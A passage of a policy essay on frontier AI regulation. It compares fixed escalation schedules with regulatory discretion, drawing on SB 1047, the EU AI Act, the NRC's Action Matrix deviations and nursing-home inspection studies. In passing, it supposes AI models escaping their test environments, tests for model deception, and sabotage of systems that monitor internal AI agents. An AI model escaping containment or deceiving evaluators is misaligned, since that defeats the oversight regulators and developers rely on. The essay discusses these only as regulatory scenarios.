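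Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found both errors in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No research had shown that models above this threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

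In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, which made the threshold under-inclusive. It would have become over-inclusive later, as computing became cheaper and ordinary models crossed it. The bill's drafters partly anticipated this and added a condition that the computing must have cost at least $100 million.

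SB 1047 used its threshold to decide who had duties, but the same mistakes would follow if crossing the threshold triggered an audit or a halt. Officials with discretion could have looked at o1-mini's results and asked for more tests, regardless of what its training cost. They could also have ignored a model that exceeded 10²⁶ operations but had weak capabilities.

### How often the same question comes up

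The government works out once what a rule requires, while officials, courts and company lawyers have to work out what a standard requires in each case. Kaplow (1992) explained in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule is more attractive when the same kind of case comes up often.

Kaplow was writing about what the law requires of people, but his reasoning also applies to a regulator's responses. Suppose that writing and testing an escalation schedule costs $30 million. Assessing one company for one quarter costs $200,000 in staff time if officials decide afresh what to do, and $50,000 if they apply the schedule, so each use of the schedule saves $150,000.

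| | About 95 reactors | Six AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments a year | 380 | 24 |
| Saving a year | $57 million | $3.6 million |
| Time to recover the $30 million | About six months | More than eight years |

The developers' figure assumes that the schedule remains usable for eight years. If changes in the technology forced the regulator to start again after two years, it would have saved only $7.2 million of the $30 million. Much of the original work would also have been spent preparing for situations that never arose.

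This calculation is too favorable to the nuclear schedule, though. Most of the 380 assessments concern plants with nothing wrong, and the NRC issues only about eight findings above Green in a year. If the schedule saved staff time only on those findings, it would take 25 years to pay for itself. Staff costs are also small compared with what a decision can cost a company. A place on the NRC's old watch list could cost $250 million or more. A schedule that led one AI developer to prevent one serious accident would be worth far more than $30 million, even if it was rarely used.

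So Kaplow's argument from administrative cost is not enough to rule out fixed responses to AI developers. The frequency of cases matters more for the experience it gives the regulator than for its effect on cost. A regulator that has handled hundreds of similar cases has a fair idea of which responses work and can write them into a schedule. With only three or four dissimilar cases to draw on, it would mostly be guessing, and a schedule would commit it to those guesses.

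### When more detail brings less certainty

Adding exceptions to a rule that catches the wrong cases can make the rule harder to understand or apply. The legal scholar Colin Diver described this kind of trade-off in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). He thought a rule should have a clear meaning, be easy to apply and produce results that match its purpose, and he showed that improving one of these qualities often damages another.

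His example was a rule to stop unsafe pilots from flying airliners. A ban at the age of sixty is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and lets unfit younger ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk fits the purpose, but a pilot cannot easily tell whether it applies to him. A long table combining age with medical readings might fit the purpose almost as well, but pilots and officials would struggle to use it.

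John Braithwaite, who studies how regulation works in practice, argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that principles give more certainty than precise rules when the activity is complex, changeable and worth a lot of money. Companies can pay advisers to find a way around each precise rule, the regulator writes another rule to close the gap, and eventually nobody can predict how the rules apply together to a new case. He preferred to make the principles binding and treat the detailed rules as guidance on what the principles usually require. He accepted that precise rules give more certainty when the activity is simple and stable and no great economic interests are at stake.

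The computing threshold shows how this could happen in AI. Even with a definite number such as 10²⁶, someone has to decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, or work repeated after a training run fails. If a model goes on learning after release, the count might have to include all the computing that its users consume. A company just under the threshold would have good reason to dispute each of these questions, and regulators might have to audit its training records to check its count.

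In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) worried that officials who find a rule's result absurd, but may not openly depart from the rule, may do so quietly, so that the discretion it was meant to remove continues out of sight. He wanted officials and citizens to have a legitimate way to soften rules, and he thought the choice between rules and discretion depended on context. In *Problems with Minimalism* (Sunstein, 2006), he also warned against too much enthusiasm for case-by-case judgment. He pointed out that judges who prefer narrow rulings tied to the facts of a case leave heavy burdens for whoever decides the next one, and that this may well produce more errors.

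These arguments apply more strongly to triggers than to responses, since a company under the Action Matrix has more to gain from contesting a colour than from contesting the inspection that follows. Kaplow urges caution in comparing crude rules with subtle standards, because a rule can be elaborate and officials applying a standard may look at only one or two facts.

### Principles first, rules later

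*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter revised in August 2025, is the fullest application of these ideas to frontier AI. It recommends starting with broad duties, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level, and letting developers work out how to meet them. Regulators and independent auditors would watch developers closely, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. As good practice became clearer, more of the duties would turn into specific rules.

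Close oversight might include placing regulators permanently in developers' offices, much as the NRC places resident inspectors at reactors. Before releasing a model, a developer might also have to submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. The regulator would then look for weaknesses in the argument instead of prescribing how to make the model safe.

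Schuett and colleagues applied the approach to nine safety practices and thought that the law could already list the categories of information that developers must report. They were more cautious about setting specific rules for preventing misuse. Developers had mostly trained models to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding answers that people rated highly, but newer research suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations might work better. A law that required the older technique could have held back this improvement. A standard could instead set a goal, such as how well a model must resist users who try to trick it into ignoring its restrictions.

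They named seven assumptions behind their recommendations and said that a heavier use of rules might be better if some of them proved wrong. Developments in 2025 and 2026 bear on most of the seven:

| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Supported. By mid-2025 nearly all frontier developers had adopted o1's method, which made training computation a poorer guide to capability, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. |
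| Many safety practices are still immature | Mostly supported. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues could set an exact trigger for automated AI research but not for biological weapons. |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Some support. The trigger for automated research came from OpenAI's own framework. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public's interest | Some support. Anterola and colleagues describe competitive pressure to weaken thresholds, and Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped cyber attacks as a category, though it may have had other reasons. |
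| Regulators lack expertise and information | Weaker on information, because the European Commission has been able to demand it and to evaluate models since August 2026. Those powers do not supply expertise. |
| Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules | Hardly tested, since the Commission's enforcement powers are so new. |
| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Supported as far as money goes. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build. |

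The evidence best supports the claim that the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. The assumption about incentives is weaker support for discretion and, according to the chapter itself, could point either way. Companies with poor incentives may interpret a principle in their own favour, or follow a rule's wording while ignoring its purpose. Volkswagen, which the chapter cites, programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

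Even if a wealthy developer can survive not knowing how a regulator will respond, that may not help the case for discretion. The developer may put off building safeguards if it expects the regulator to relent once a model is finished, as the government does in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example.

### From a developer's duties to a regulator's response

Schuett and colleagues mainly ask how specific a developer's duties should be, and deliberately set aside how regulators should enforce them. They say that regulators correcting bad practices "will likely need considerable flexibility and discretion", but do not defend this at length. A regulator could accept all their recommendations about duties and still publish a fixed response to each grade of failure.

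Something similar happened in nuclear regulation. According to the chapter, the NRC moved towards broader, more principle-based requirements from the 1990s, after detailed ones had proved burdensome without preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC adopted the Action Matrix in 2000, during this shift. It was therefore limiting its own discretion in responding to failures while giving companies more freedom in how they met their duties.

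The argument supports leaving the response to the regulator only if ignorance about good practice also prevents officials from grading failures or choosing remedies. This is often plausible. If nobody knows how well a test detects deception by a model, nobody can say whether skipping it was a White failure or a Red one, or whether the developer should run the test, strengthen its monitoring or withdraw the model. The NRC, by contrast, can grade a broken pump because decades of data allow its analysts to estimate the added chance of core damage.

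Officials can recognise some failures without understanding the model, such as when a developer hides a test result, refuses to let inspectors in or misses a reporting deadline. The case for discretion is strongest when a failure is hard to grade, so it is much weaker when the failure is withholding information from the regulator.

In their paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose *entity-based regulation*, in which the regulator would judge large AI developers as organisations instead of judging particular models or uses. The US has long regulated banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and the risks depend on how the whole firm behaves. Ball joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy after writing the paper.

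Some of the dangers that concern advocates of discretion do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a model carefully but let someone steal the research that would allow a rival to build another. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. A regulator that examined only finished models would miss both. If it followed the company for several years, it could learn whether managers report problems early and keep their promises, which is the kind of knowledge a regulator with discretion is supposed to use.

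However, their proposal concerns whom a law covers, and it begins with a fixed spending threshold. A developer might come under the law once its annual spending on AI research passed a set amount, which they expect to be a steadier guide than training computation. They leave open how strict the resulting duties should be. Regulating the company is compatible with a fixed schedule, since the Action Matrix itself responds to the record of a plant and its management. But regulating the company does give a discretionary regulator more information to use.

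### What each kind of mistake costs

Economists and political scientists have a simple model of when to let an agency use its judgment. The economist Bengt Holmström developed the theory of delegation from the late 1970s, and David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran used it in *Delegating Powers* (1999) to study when Congress leaves decisions to agencies. The version below also accounts for officials who make mistakes and rules that go out of date.

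Every response can be placed on a scale from 0 (no action) to 10 (a complete halt). If *s* is the best response to a particular case and *a* is the regulator's response, the loss to the public is (*a* − *s*)², so an error of two steps is four times as bad as an error of one.

Under discretion, the regulator aims at *s* but misses in two ways. It has a bias, *b*, a constant lean towards leniency or harshness, which might come from capture or from fear of criticism. It also makes errors, *e*, which vary from case to case and average zero. Its response is therefore *s* + *b* + *e*, and the loss is (*b* + *e*)², or *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². The middle term averages out to zero because the errors do, which leaves an expected loss of:

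*b*² + the variance of *e*

A fixed rule assigns a response to each value of a metric, such as a test score. Suppose its authors chose the best average response for every score. Two models with the same score may still need different treatment, and the variance of the best response among such cases is *v*, the part that the metric leaves unexplained. If the technology has changed since then, the best response at each score may have shifted by an amount *d*, the drift. The expected loss is then:

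*v* + *d*²

The rule is better when *v* + *d*² is smaller than *b*² plus the variance of the regulator's errors. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. In the AI cases, the best response shifts by half a step each year, so a schedule written four years ago is now two steps out of date.

| Situation | Loss under discretion | Loss under a fixed rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
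| Familiar technology, slight drift | 1² + 2 = 3 | 1.5 + 0.5² = 1.75 | Rule |
| Frontier AI, four-year-old schedule | 1² + 4 = 5 | 4 + 2² = 8 | Discretion |
| The same, with a strongly biased regulator | 2.5² + 4 = 10.25 | 4 + 2² = 8 | Rule |
| Frontier AI, one-year-old schedule | 1² + 4 = 5 | 4 + 0.5² = 4.25 | Rule |

Because the harm from drift depends on the square of the drift, it grows slowly at first and then quickly. With these figures, the schedule does better than a mildly biased regulator for two years, equally well when the drift reaches one step, and worse after that. A government that could revise its schedule every year would have much less reason to prefer discretion than one that needed four years to pass an amendment.

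Someone could accept every step of the model and take either side, depending on how large they think these four quantities are. People who favour fixed responses usually think that bias is large, because companies have much to gain from leniency. They may add that inexperienced officials make large errors. People who favour discretion think that existing metrics miss much of what matters, so *v* is large, and that AI changes fast enough to make *d* large within a year or two.

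The model's rule is also less prone to bias and error than the Action Matrix, because the staff who assign the matrix's colours can introduce both. A rule avoids these problems completely only if it uses a measurement that officials cannot influence, and such measurements may be less informative about the danger.

Two other simplifications matter for AI. The model takes each case as given, so it leaves out accidents that companies prevent because they fear a guaranteed response. Including those would favour the rule. The model also treats a response two steps too lenient as no worse than one two steps too harsh. If leniency could lead to a catastrophe, the direction of a regulator's bias would matter as much as its size, and a bias towards harshness might be desirable.

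### A regulator that does not yet exist

Discretion requires a regulator that understands frontier models and can say no to the companies that build them. Critics reply that no government has such a regulator. Schuett and colleagues concede much of this when they assume that regulators have limited expertise. In the illustration, doubling the variance of the regulator's errors from 4 to 8 raises the loss under discretion to 9, which is higher than the loss under even the four-year-old schedule.

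Defenders of discretion can answer that the same inexperienced officials would have to write any escalation schedule, and that their mistakes would apply to every company until someone amended it. The NRC took sixteen years to correct the two-White threshold for Column 3, which had no documented technical basis. A wrong decision in a single case does less lasting harm, provided officials do not treat it as a precedent.

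They can also say that judging a developer's work takes less expertise than designing it. An official reading a safety case can bring in independent specialists and ask the developer to explain any step that looks weak. This is a reasonable answer as long as the regulator has access to the evidence and time to examine it. It would be less convincing if a developer submitted a thousand-page safety case one week before release.

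Independence is harder to secure than expertise. A government can hire experts, but much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are only five to ten US frontier developers. Officials who work in those companies' offices, rely on them for information and may later want jobs there will find it hard to stay detached. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and developers to collaborate and warn of the danger of capture, but their main remedies, more expertise and independent auditors, address ignorance better than bias.

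The nuclear comparison makes this worry more serious. As the chapter notes, the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more about it than the industry did. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry. Even with that early advantage, the NRC used its discretion before 2000 in ways that both the industry and its critics called arbitrary.

A new regulator could limit the damage by reserving its discretion for questions that need technical judgment and setting its responses to late reports, missing records and refused inspections in advance. An official can tell that a report due within fifteen days arrived after forty without understanding how the model works. Schuett and colleagues already accept specific rules for some reporting duties, so this would extend their approach only modestly.

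## The case for fixed triggers that can be overridden on the record

Even a schedule limited to simple failures will sometimes prescribe a response that everyone involved can see is wrong. A third position is to keep the schedule but allow *overrides*. Each trigger sets the regulator's default response, and a named official may choose a stricter or more lenient one by publishing written reasons. The NRC calls such an override a deviation.

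A schedule might require any AI developer whose model gets out of its test environment to suspend similar tests for a month. For the two developers whose models did get out, a senior official could shorten the suspension for the one that called within the hour and lengthen it for the one that could not find its logs, but she would have to explain both decisions. If she did nothing, both would be suspended for a month, whereas under full discretion neither would be suspended. The main attraction of this design is that an official has to sign for any *forbearance*, which is when a regulator holds back from action that its own information would justify.

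### A rule as a strong presumption

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the best-known answer to the objection that a rule with an override is not a rule. Schauer defines a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fits badly. For example, a restaurant's ban on dogs keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, even though the reason for the ban does not apply to it. A waiter who admits any dog that seems harmless is using the ban as a rule of thumb, while one who would never admit any dog is treating it as absolute.

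Schauer thought that American judges usually follow a legal rule unless they have "a reason of great strength" not to. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied a statute that required claimants to file "before December 31", an obvious drafting mistake, and ruled against claimants who had filed on 31 December. But in 1889 New York's highest court refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim, although the rules on wills entitled him to. The 1985 ruling would be hard to explain if judges simply did what seemed best in each case, and the 1889 ruling would be hard to explain if they treated rules as absolute.

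An official could also decide in each case how much weight to give the value of having a rule. Postema (1991) saw no real difference between this and Schauer's presumption. Schauer replied that the two differ in who sets the weight. Under a presumption, the official can find reasons that outweigh the rule but cannot decide that it has no weight in a particular case. He added that officials who may reconsider their own role in each case will usually give themselves more power.

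Another objection is that officials cannot know whether there is a strong reason to override a rule without examining the whole case, so the rule neither saves work nor constrains them. Schauer tentatively answered that officials only need to take a "peek". They follow the rule unless they notice something obviously wrong, and they do not go looking for it. This is plausible for a regulator that handles many routine cases, but less so for one that oversees six AI developers, each of which can pay lawyers to make sure officials notice a problem with applying the rule.

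A strong presumption in favor of the schedule can work better than either always following it or leaving the decision to an official's judgment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the schedule prescribes the right response in 90 cases out of 100. An official who departs from it whenever she thinks it is wrong catches 8 of the 10 bad prescriptions but wrongly rejects 18 of the 90 good ones. If she departs only on very strong evidence, she catches 5 of the bad ones but wrongly rejects only 2 of the good ones.

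| How the official uses the schedule | Errors if it is right in 90 cases of 100 | Errors if it is right in 50 cases of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 10 | 50 |
| Departs only on very strong evidence | 7 | About 26 |
| Departs whenever she thinks it is wrong | 20 | 20 |

The second column of errors applies the same rates of success and misjudgment to a badly outdated schedule, and the strong presumption then does worse than ordinary judgment. An override can therefore correct a good schedule's occasional mistakes, but it cannot make up for a bad schedule. The table also counts every error equally, which would be wrong if some errors could lead to a catastrophe.

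### How the NRC departs from its own table

The NRC's founding proposal for its current oversight system said the Action Matrix should not be "excessively rigid", and the agency has allowed deviations from the start. The NRC manual sets no firm test for granting one. It says the prescribed actions may not be appropriate "in rare instances", such as when the colour-grading procedures did not anticipate a type of finding and the matrix would therefore prescribe the wrong level of attention. The presumption against deviating gets most of its strength from the procedure for granting a deviation.

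To deviate from the matrix, a regional office must first write a memorandum setting out the plant's problems, what the matrix requires, what the region would do instead and why. The head of the NRC's reactor office must concur before the executive director decides. If the executive director approves, he or she informs the commissioners, and the agency sends the signed memorandum to the licensee and then publishes it. Staff must also write up what caused the deviation and whether the guidance should change, and share any recommended changes with the other regions. The NRC chose the executive director as the approving official so that regions would not each develop their own standard for what justifies a deviation. It has a similar process for reactors under construction.

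The NRC's public list of deviations from the Action Matrix in its Reactor Oversight Process (*ROP Action Matrix Deviations*) has 23 entries from August 2002 to February 2015. Seventeen of these deviations raised or prolonged oversight, and six lowered, delayed or waived it.

| Direction | Main cause | Entries | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised or prolonged | Plant recovering from serious earlier problems | 6 | Indian Point 2, Cooper, Davis-Besse |
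| Raised or prolonged | Contaminated groundwater | 5 | Indian Point, Vermont Yankee |
| Raised or prolonged | Safety culture or human performance | 4 | Salem/Hope Creek, San Onofre, Palisades |
| Raised or prolonged | Inattentive security guards | 1 | Peach Bottom |
| Raised or prolonged | Deteriorating concrete | 1 | Seabrook |
| Lowered | Matrix overstated how serious or widespread the problem was | 3 | Waterford, Perry, Monticello |
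| Lowered | No public memorandum | 1 | Oconee |
| Waived | NRC had already inspected the problem | 1 | Point Beach |
| Delayed | NRC inspectors needed more time | 1 | Browns Ferry |

The total of 23 is probably one too high, because the July 2006 and August 2007 entries for Davis-Besse both describe an extension of extra oversight from August 2006 to July 2007. Renewals also make the list look more lopsided than it is. Indian Point alone has six entries. Counting each continuous episode once gives ten upward deviations and six downward ones.

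### Four deviations

**Indian Point**, north of New York City, shows how long an override can last. In March 2003 the NRC deviated from the matrix to watch Unit 2 more closely as the plant recovered from long-standing problems, and it renewed the deviation a year later. In October 2005 it approved another because of radioactive tritium contamination linked to the used-fuel pool, and because the system for warning the public in an emergency was unreliable. The matrix's colour ratings did not reflect either problem well enough to trigger the oversight the NRC wanted. The executive director renewed this deviation in December 2006, 2007 and 2008, the last time because the company had still not met the conditions for ending it. The extra oversight was due to run through 2009.

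Annual renewal was useful because the executive director had to decide again whether the deviation was still needed. But after four years the arrangement looked more like an unwritten NRC rule for contaminated groundwater. In 2005 staff expected no change to the assessment programme, although they noted that tritium might be a problem at other plants too. In 2010 the NRC approved a deviation for groundwater contamination at Vermont Yankee.

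At **Salem and Hope Creek**, neighbouring plants in New Jersey, the concern was whether workers felt free to raise safety issues, a problem that may not lead to broken equipment for years. The NRC approved closer oversight in August 2004 and renewed it in July 2005. It also used the case in a wider effort to bring safety culture into its oversight, and expected the changes to prevent similar deviations. But it needed another deviation in 2010 for San Onofre, in California, after long-standing problems with human performance and a sharp rise in allegations, and one in 2012 for Palisades, in Michigan, mainly over safety culture.

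Waterford, in Louisiana, is the clearest case of a trigger going wrong. In 2006 the plant had a Red indicator for the availability of its high-pressure water injection system and a Yellow one for its residual heat removal system. Together they required the Column 4 response, including the large 95003 inspection. Staff concluded that the risk was at a Green level, and the executive director approved the Column 1 response instead. Without an override, the regulator would have had to spend months investigating a problem its own staff considered minor, or find a pretext for changing an indicator's colour.

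The Monticello plant in Minnesota is harder to judge. It entered Column 3 in the second quarter of 2013 because of a Yellow finding, which inspectors did not close until December 2014. In that same quarter, the plant received a security finding worse than Green. Under the rules at the time, the new finding would have moved the plant to Column 4 because the earlier problem had lasted so long, but the executive director put it in Column 2. The NRC reasoned that the plant had just passed two inspections and showed no sign of organisation-wide problems. It also added a safety culture inspection that Column 2 did not require.

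This was a reasonable decision, but the matrix was not obviously wrong. The rule was meant to catch plants that recovered slowly and then slipped again, and Monticello was arguably one of them. Staff based the deviation on a judgment that the plant's problems were not connected, whereas at Waterford they had a risk estimate that contradicted the indicators. The NRC's current manual also says that a deviation should change the agency's response but not the plant's column, so Monticello would now have to appear in Column 4 even if it received a milder response. This is sensible because the public can then see both what the evidence warranted and what the regulator chose to do.

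### What the deviations taught the NRC

Eleven of the 17 upward entries, or seven of the ten episodes, concerned problems that the indicators and graded findings had not captured. The NRC mainly used overrides to act on dangers for which nobody had written a trigger, although overrides are usually defended as a way to spare companies from harsh rules. A schedule that allowed only downward overrides would not have helped at Indian Point or Salem. Upward overrides matter for AI because the most worrying problems may be ones that no existing test covers.

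Several deviations also led the NRC to revise its guidance. After Indian Point 2 and Cooper, a plant in Nebraska, it let regional offices continue some of the closer oversight for a year after a plant left Column 4. After Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with deep corrosion in its reactor vessel lid, it extended this to plants coming out of a long shutdown. The inspection at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, was delayed partly because staff had misread the definition of a repeated problem, so the agency promised to clarify it.

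Recorded overrides show a regulator where its schedule fits badly. Three of the six downward deviations (Browns Ferry, Perry and Monticello) involved the same trigger for Column 4, a problem that had lasted too long. One override might reflect an unusual plant, but three involving the same trigger suggest that the trigger needs attention. A regulator with full discretion could learn this only if its officials wrote down what they would normally have done and why they did something else.

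The groundwater cases show that a record does not guarantee learning. The NRC examined the cause each time and still kept handling the problem through exceptions for years. The public record is also incomplete. The agency withheld the Oconee memorandum for privacy reasons, so the public knows that the South Carolina plant received a smaller inspection than the matrix required, but not why. AI developers would often ask a regulator to withhold its reasons to protect trade secrets or security, and some of those requests would be justified.

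### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act already contains a presumption that officials can set aside. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "high-impact capabilities" and should be classed as a model with systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present such risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

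The Commission can also add to the class a model that falls below the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. Officials could therefore have included a model like o1-mini, which performed well but was too small for California's proposed threshold.

The company requests this exception and has to prove its case, whereas a regional office requests an NRC deviation. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, but the Act does not expressly require it to publish its reasons for excluding one. The threshold creates a presumption about which developers have the heavier duties, and the override applies only to that presumption. The Commission has discretion over how to respond if a developer breaks those duties.

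Training computation is a weak measure of danger, so the power to change the threshold may matter more than the power to make exceptions. The Commission can change the threshold, or add other benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, then normally has three months to object. This is much faster than amending the Act.

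*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, recommended that policymakers be able to replace the measurement a trigger uses as well as update the number attached to it. California's frontier AI law provides only some of this flexibility. From 2027, a state department must advise each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, but only the legislature can change them.

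### Reviews, expiry dates and one-way rules

A weaker trigger requires the regulator to conduct a review but lets it decide what to do next. Columns 2 and 3 of the Action Matrix are close to this, since they require an inspection and a meeting but no penalty. For AI, if a model's ability to find software flaws rose suddenly, the regulator might have to examine the developer's safeguards within thirty days and publish its conclusion.

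Reviews can also vary in depth. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A trigger could move a developer up a level without any presumption that it had done something wrong.

If a trigger only requires a review, a false alarm means a few weeks of work instead of a halted product, so the regulator can set the trigger at a cautious level and rely on measurements too crude to justify a penalty. But a compulsory review only makes officials look. It does little to stop a developer from putting off safeguards if it expects the regulator to relent, because the regulator may still prefer waiting to a halt after the review.

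Expiry dates address *metric lock-in*, the continued use of a measurement as a trigger after it has stopped tracking the danger it stood for. If a trigger lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it, somebody has to check whether it still works. Two years was also the point at which the ageing schedule in the earlier illustration stopped doing better than a mildly biased regulator. But the trigger could lapse because officials are busy or companies have lobbied for delay, leaving nothing in its place. Putting the expiry date on the override, as the NRC did at Indian Point, is safer because the schedule comes back into force if nobody acts. A compulsory review of the trigger on a fixed date would provide the same check without leaving a gap.

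Some rules are easier to tighten than to loosen. The US Clean Water Act generally forbids regulators from renewing a factory's permit with weaker pollution limits, with exceptions for reasons such as new information or technical mistakes. An AI regulator could let a division head strengthen a response immediately, but allow a weaker one only after public comment and approval by the agency's head. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not distinguish in this way between deviations that strengthen a response and those that weaken it.

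The argument for a one-way rule is that officials are pressured mostly toward leniency. A company facing a halt has hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, while the people an accident might harm are scattered and usually don't know that a decision is being made. If leniency could also lead to a catastrophe, it makes sense to require more evidence before granting it.

However, a regulator with poor information will set some triggers too strictly, and a one-way rule makes those mistakes hard to correct. For example, if a computing threshold has begun to catch ordinary models, the only fix is to raise it, which loosens the trigger. A regulator could avoid much of this trouble by applying the one-way rule only to decisions about individual companies and letting the triggers themselves move either way. A developer would then find it hard to win a private exception, but could still argue in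 public that the threshold was wrong for everyone.

### Too many overrides, or too few

The danger is that exceptions become routine and the schedule stops binding anyone. This did not happen at the NRC, at least on paper. It approved six downward deviations in its first fifteen years under the matrix. Gavrilas's staff counted 84 findings above Green in the ten years to 2024, and the only deviation on the public list from that decade is Monticello's. Dorman (2023), in *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2022*, reported no deviations in 2022.

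But the count understates how often the agency departed from what the matrix would once have prescribed, because the NRC changed the definition so that some deviations no longer count. The executive director no longer has to sign off on extra oversight of a plant leaving Column 4, or on extra inspection of a technical problem unrelated to the licensee's performance (the NRC's example is the concrete at Seabrook, in New Hampshire). The exception for old design errors never counted as a deviation. Each of these choices is defensible, but a falling number of deviations may mean either that officials follow the matrix more closely or that fewer departures are counted as deviations.

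The stakes also limit what the NRC's experience can show. *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases* (Radin, 1991) suggested that Schauer's presumptions would decide mainly trivial cases, and Schauer largely agreed. He accepted that officials would tend to find a strong enough reason to set the rule aside when the stakes were high and the other considerations pointed clearly one way. Stopping the release of a model that cost $3 billion is not a trivial case. In the earlier example, waiting was slightly better than halting in every month, so an official could publish an honest and respectable reason for waiving the halt each time. Developers would expect this, and the threat of a halt would fail just as it does under full discretion.

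Requiring the official to give reasons is not enough to solve this, because she would have good ones, so the schedule has to rule some of them out. It could, for instance, forbid her from considering sales a developer loses because it left its safeguards unfinished, but let her consider evidence that a test was faulty or that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Waterford's deviation would be allowed under this rule because staff had found that the indicators exaggerated the risk, while a developer that had merely run out of time would not qualify.

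Critics from the other side doubt that officials would use an override at all. An official who follows the schedule can blame it if something goes wrong, but her name is on the memorandum if she departs from it. The NRC's internal measures may add to this caution. Its *ROP Self-Assessment Metrics Overview/Dashboard* counts deviations under a heading for the predictability of the agency's actions. A single deviation was still rated Green for 2015, so the pressure is mild, but every deviation counts against predictability, even a wise one.

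The public list has no entries between Monticello's and March 2021, when the NRC last updated the page. Possible explanations include timid officials, better guidance and better plant performance, but the list can't distinguish between them. The NRC has also cut back its own examination of the question. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the commissioners let staff suspend the annual self-assessment report to them for 2024 and 2025, along with the meeting at which senior managers review deviations.

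The earlier entries are some evidence against the fear that officials will be too timid, since they repeatedly approved extra oversight that no trigger required. But those decisions were fairly easy to sign, because they added inspections, monitoring and meetings, and the NRC's summaries do not describe any that shut a reactor. An official who would send more inspectors to Indian Point might still hesitate to halt a model earning $300 million a month if the danger was not listed in the schedule.

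A regulator could make that decision easier by letting the official impose a short halt, perhaps two weeks, on her own authority. The halt would end unless the agency's governing board voted to extend it. The regulator could also require her to respond in writing when she refuses a staff request for an override, so that she would be on record whether she granted it or not.

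## Whether judgment or a fixed schedule gives more consistent, better-aimed enforcement

An official who publishes her reasons for an override may still be wrong, and a colleague with the same facts might have decided differently. Researchers have tested how consistently officials make judgments and how well they target enforcement when regulating nursing homes, banks, reactors and factories, where there are enough cases to measure both.

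### Thirty-one standards and five hundred rules

In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards, such as respect for residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules by 1986, and state rules took the total past a thousand in most places. John Braithwaite, who later argued that principles can give more certainty than precise rules, studied both systems with Valerie Braithwaite. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), they admitted that the Australian standards had embarrassed them at first, because they could not see how two inspectors would apply such vague wording alike.

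They tested this in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as a government team of two or three, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team then each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88 percent of homes before comparing notes and in 94 percent afterwards. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93 before they conferred, where 1 means perfect consistency.

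The American studies they collected sent two teams to the same homes and checked whether both recorded the same failures.

| Where | Homes | Time between inspections | Overlap in recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams recorded 8 percent of all failures |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team recorded 25 percent of the first team's failures |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams recorded 58 percent of all failures |

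These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian ones. The American figures count only rules that at least one team thought the home had broken, while the Australian figures count every rating, including those where both sides were satisfied. If the Wisconsin teams were checking about 500 rules in each home, they agreed on roughly 96 percent of them, because both passed nearly everything.

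A fairer comparison corrects for the agreement expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the Wisconsin teams would score about 0.13. An Australian standard with 88 percent agreement would score about 0.75 if 58 percent of homes met it, the average across all the standards in the sample. These rough calculations suggest that the Australian advantage was real.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not remember hundreds of rules, so they noticed a problem first and then looked for a rule to record it under. One said she could pick a rule the home had broken before, which created a repeat violation, or a lesser rule with "no real consequences". The extra rules gave her more discretion over the outcome. Australian teams discussed the evidence on all 31 standards, listed good and bad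 points for each, and explained their ratings to the home's managers in person.

The difference was probably not just national. When researchers in Wisconsin gave American professionals only 11 criteria, teams visiting nine homes reached a reliability of 0.78.

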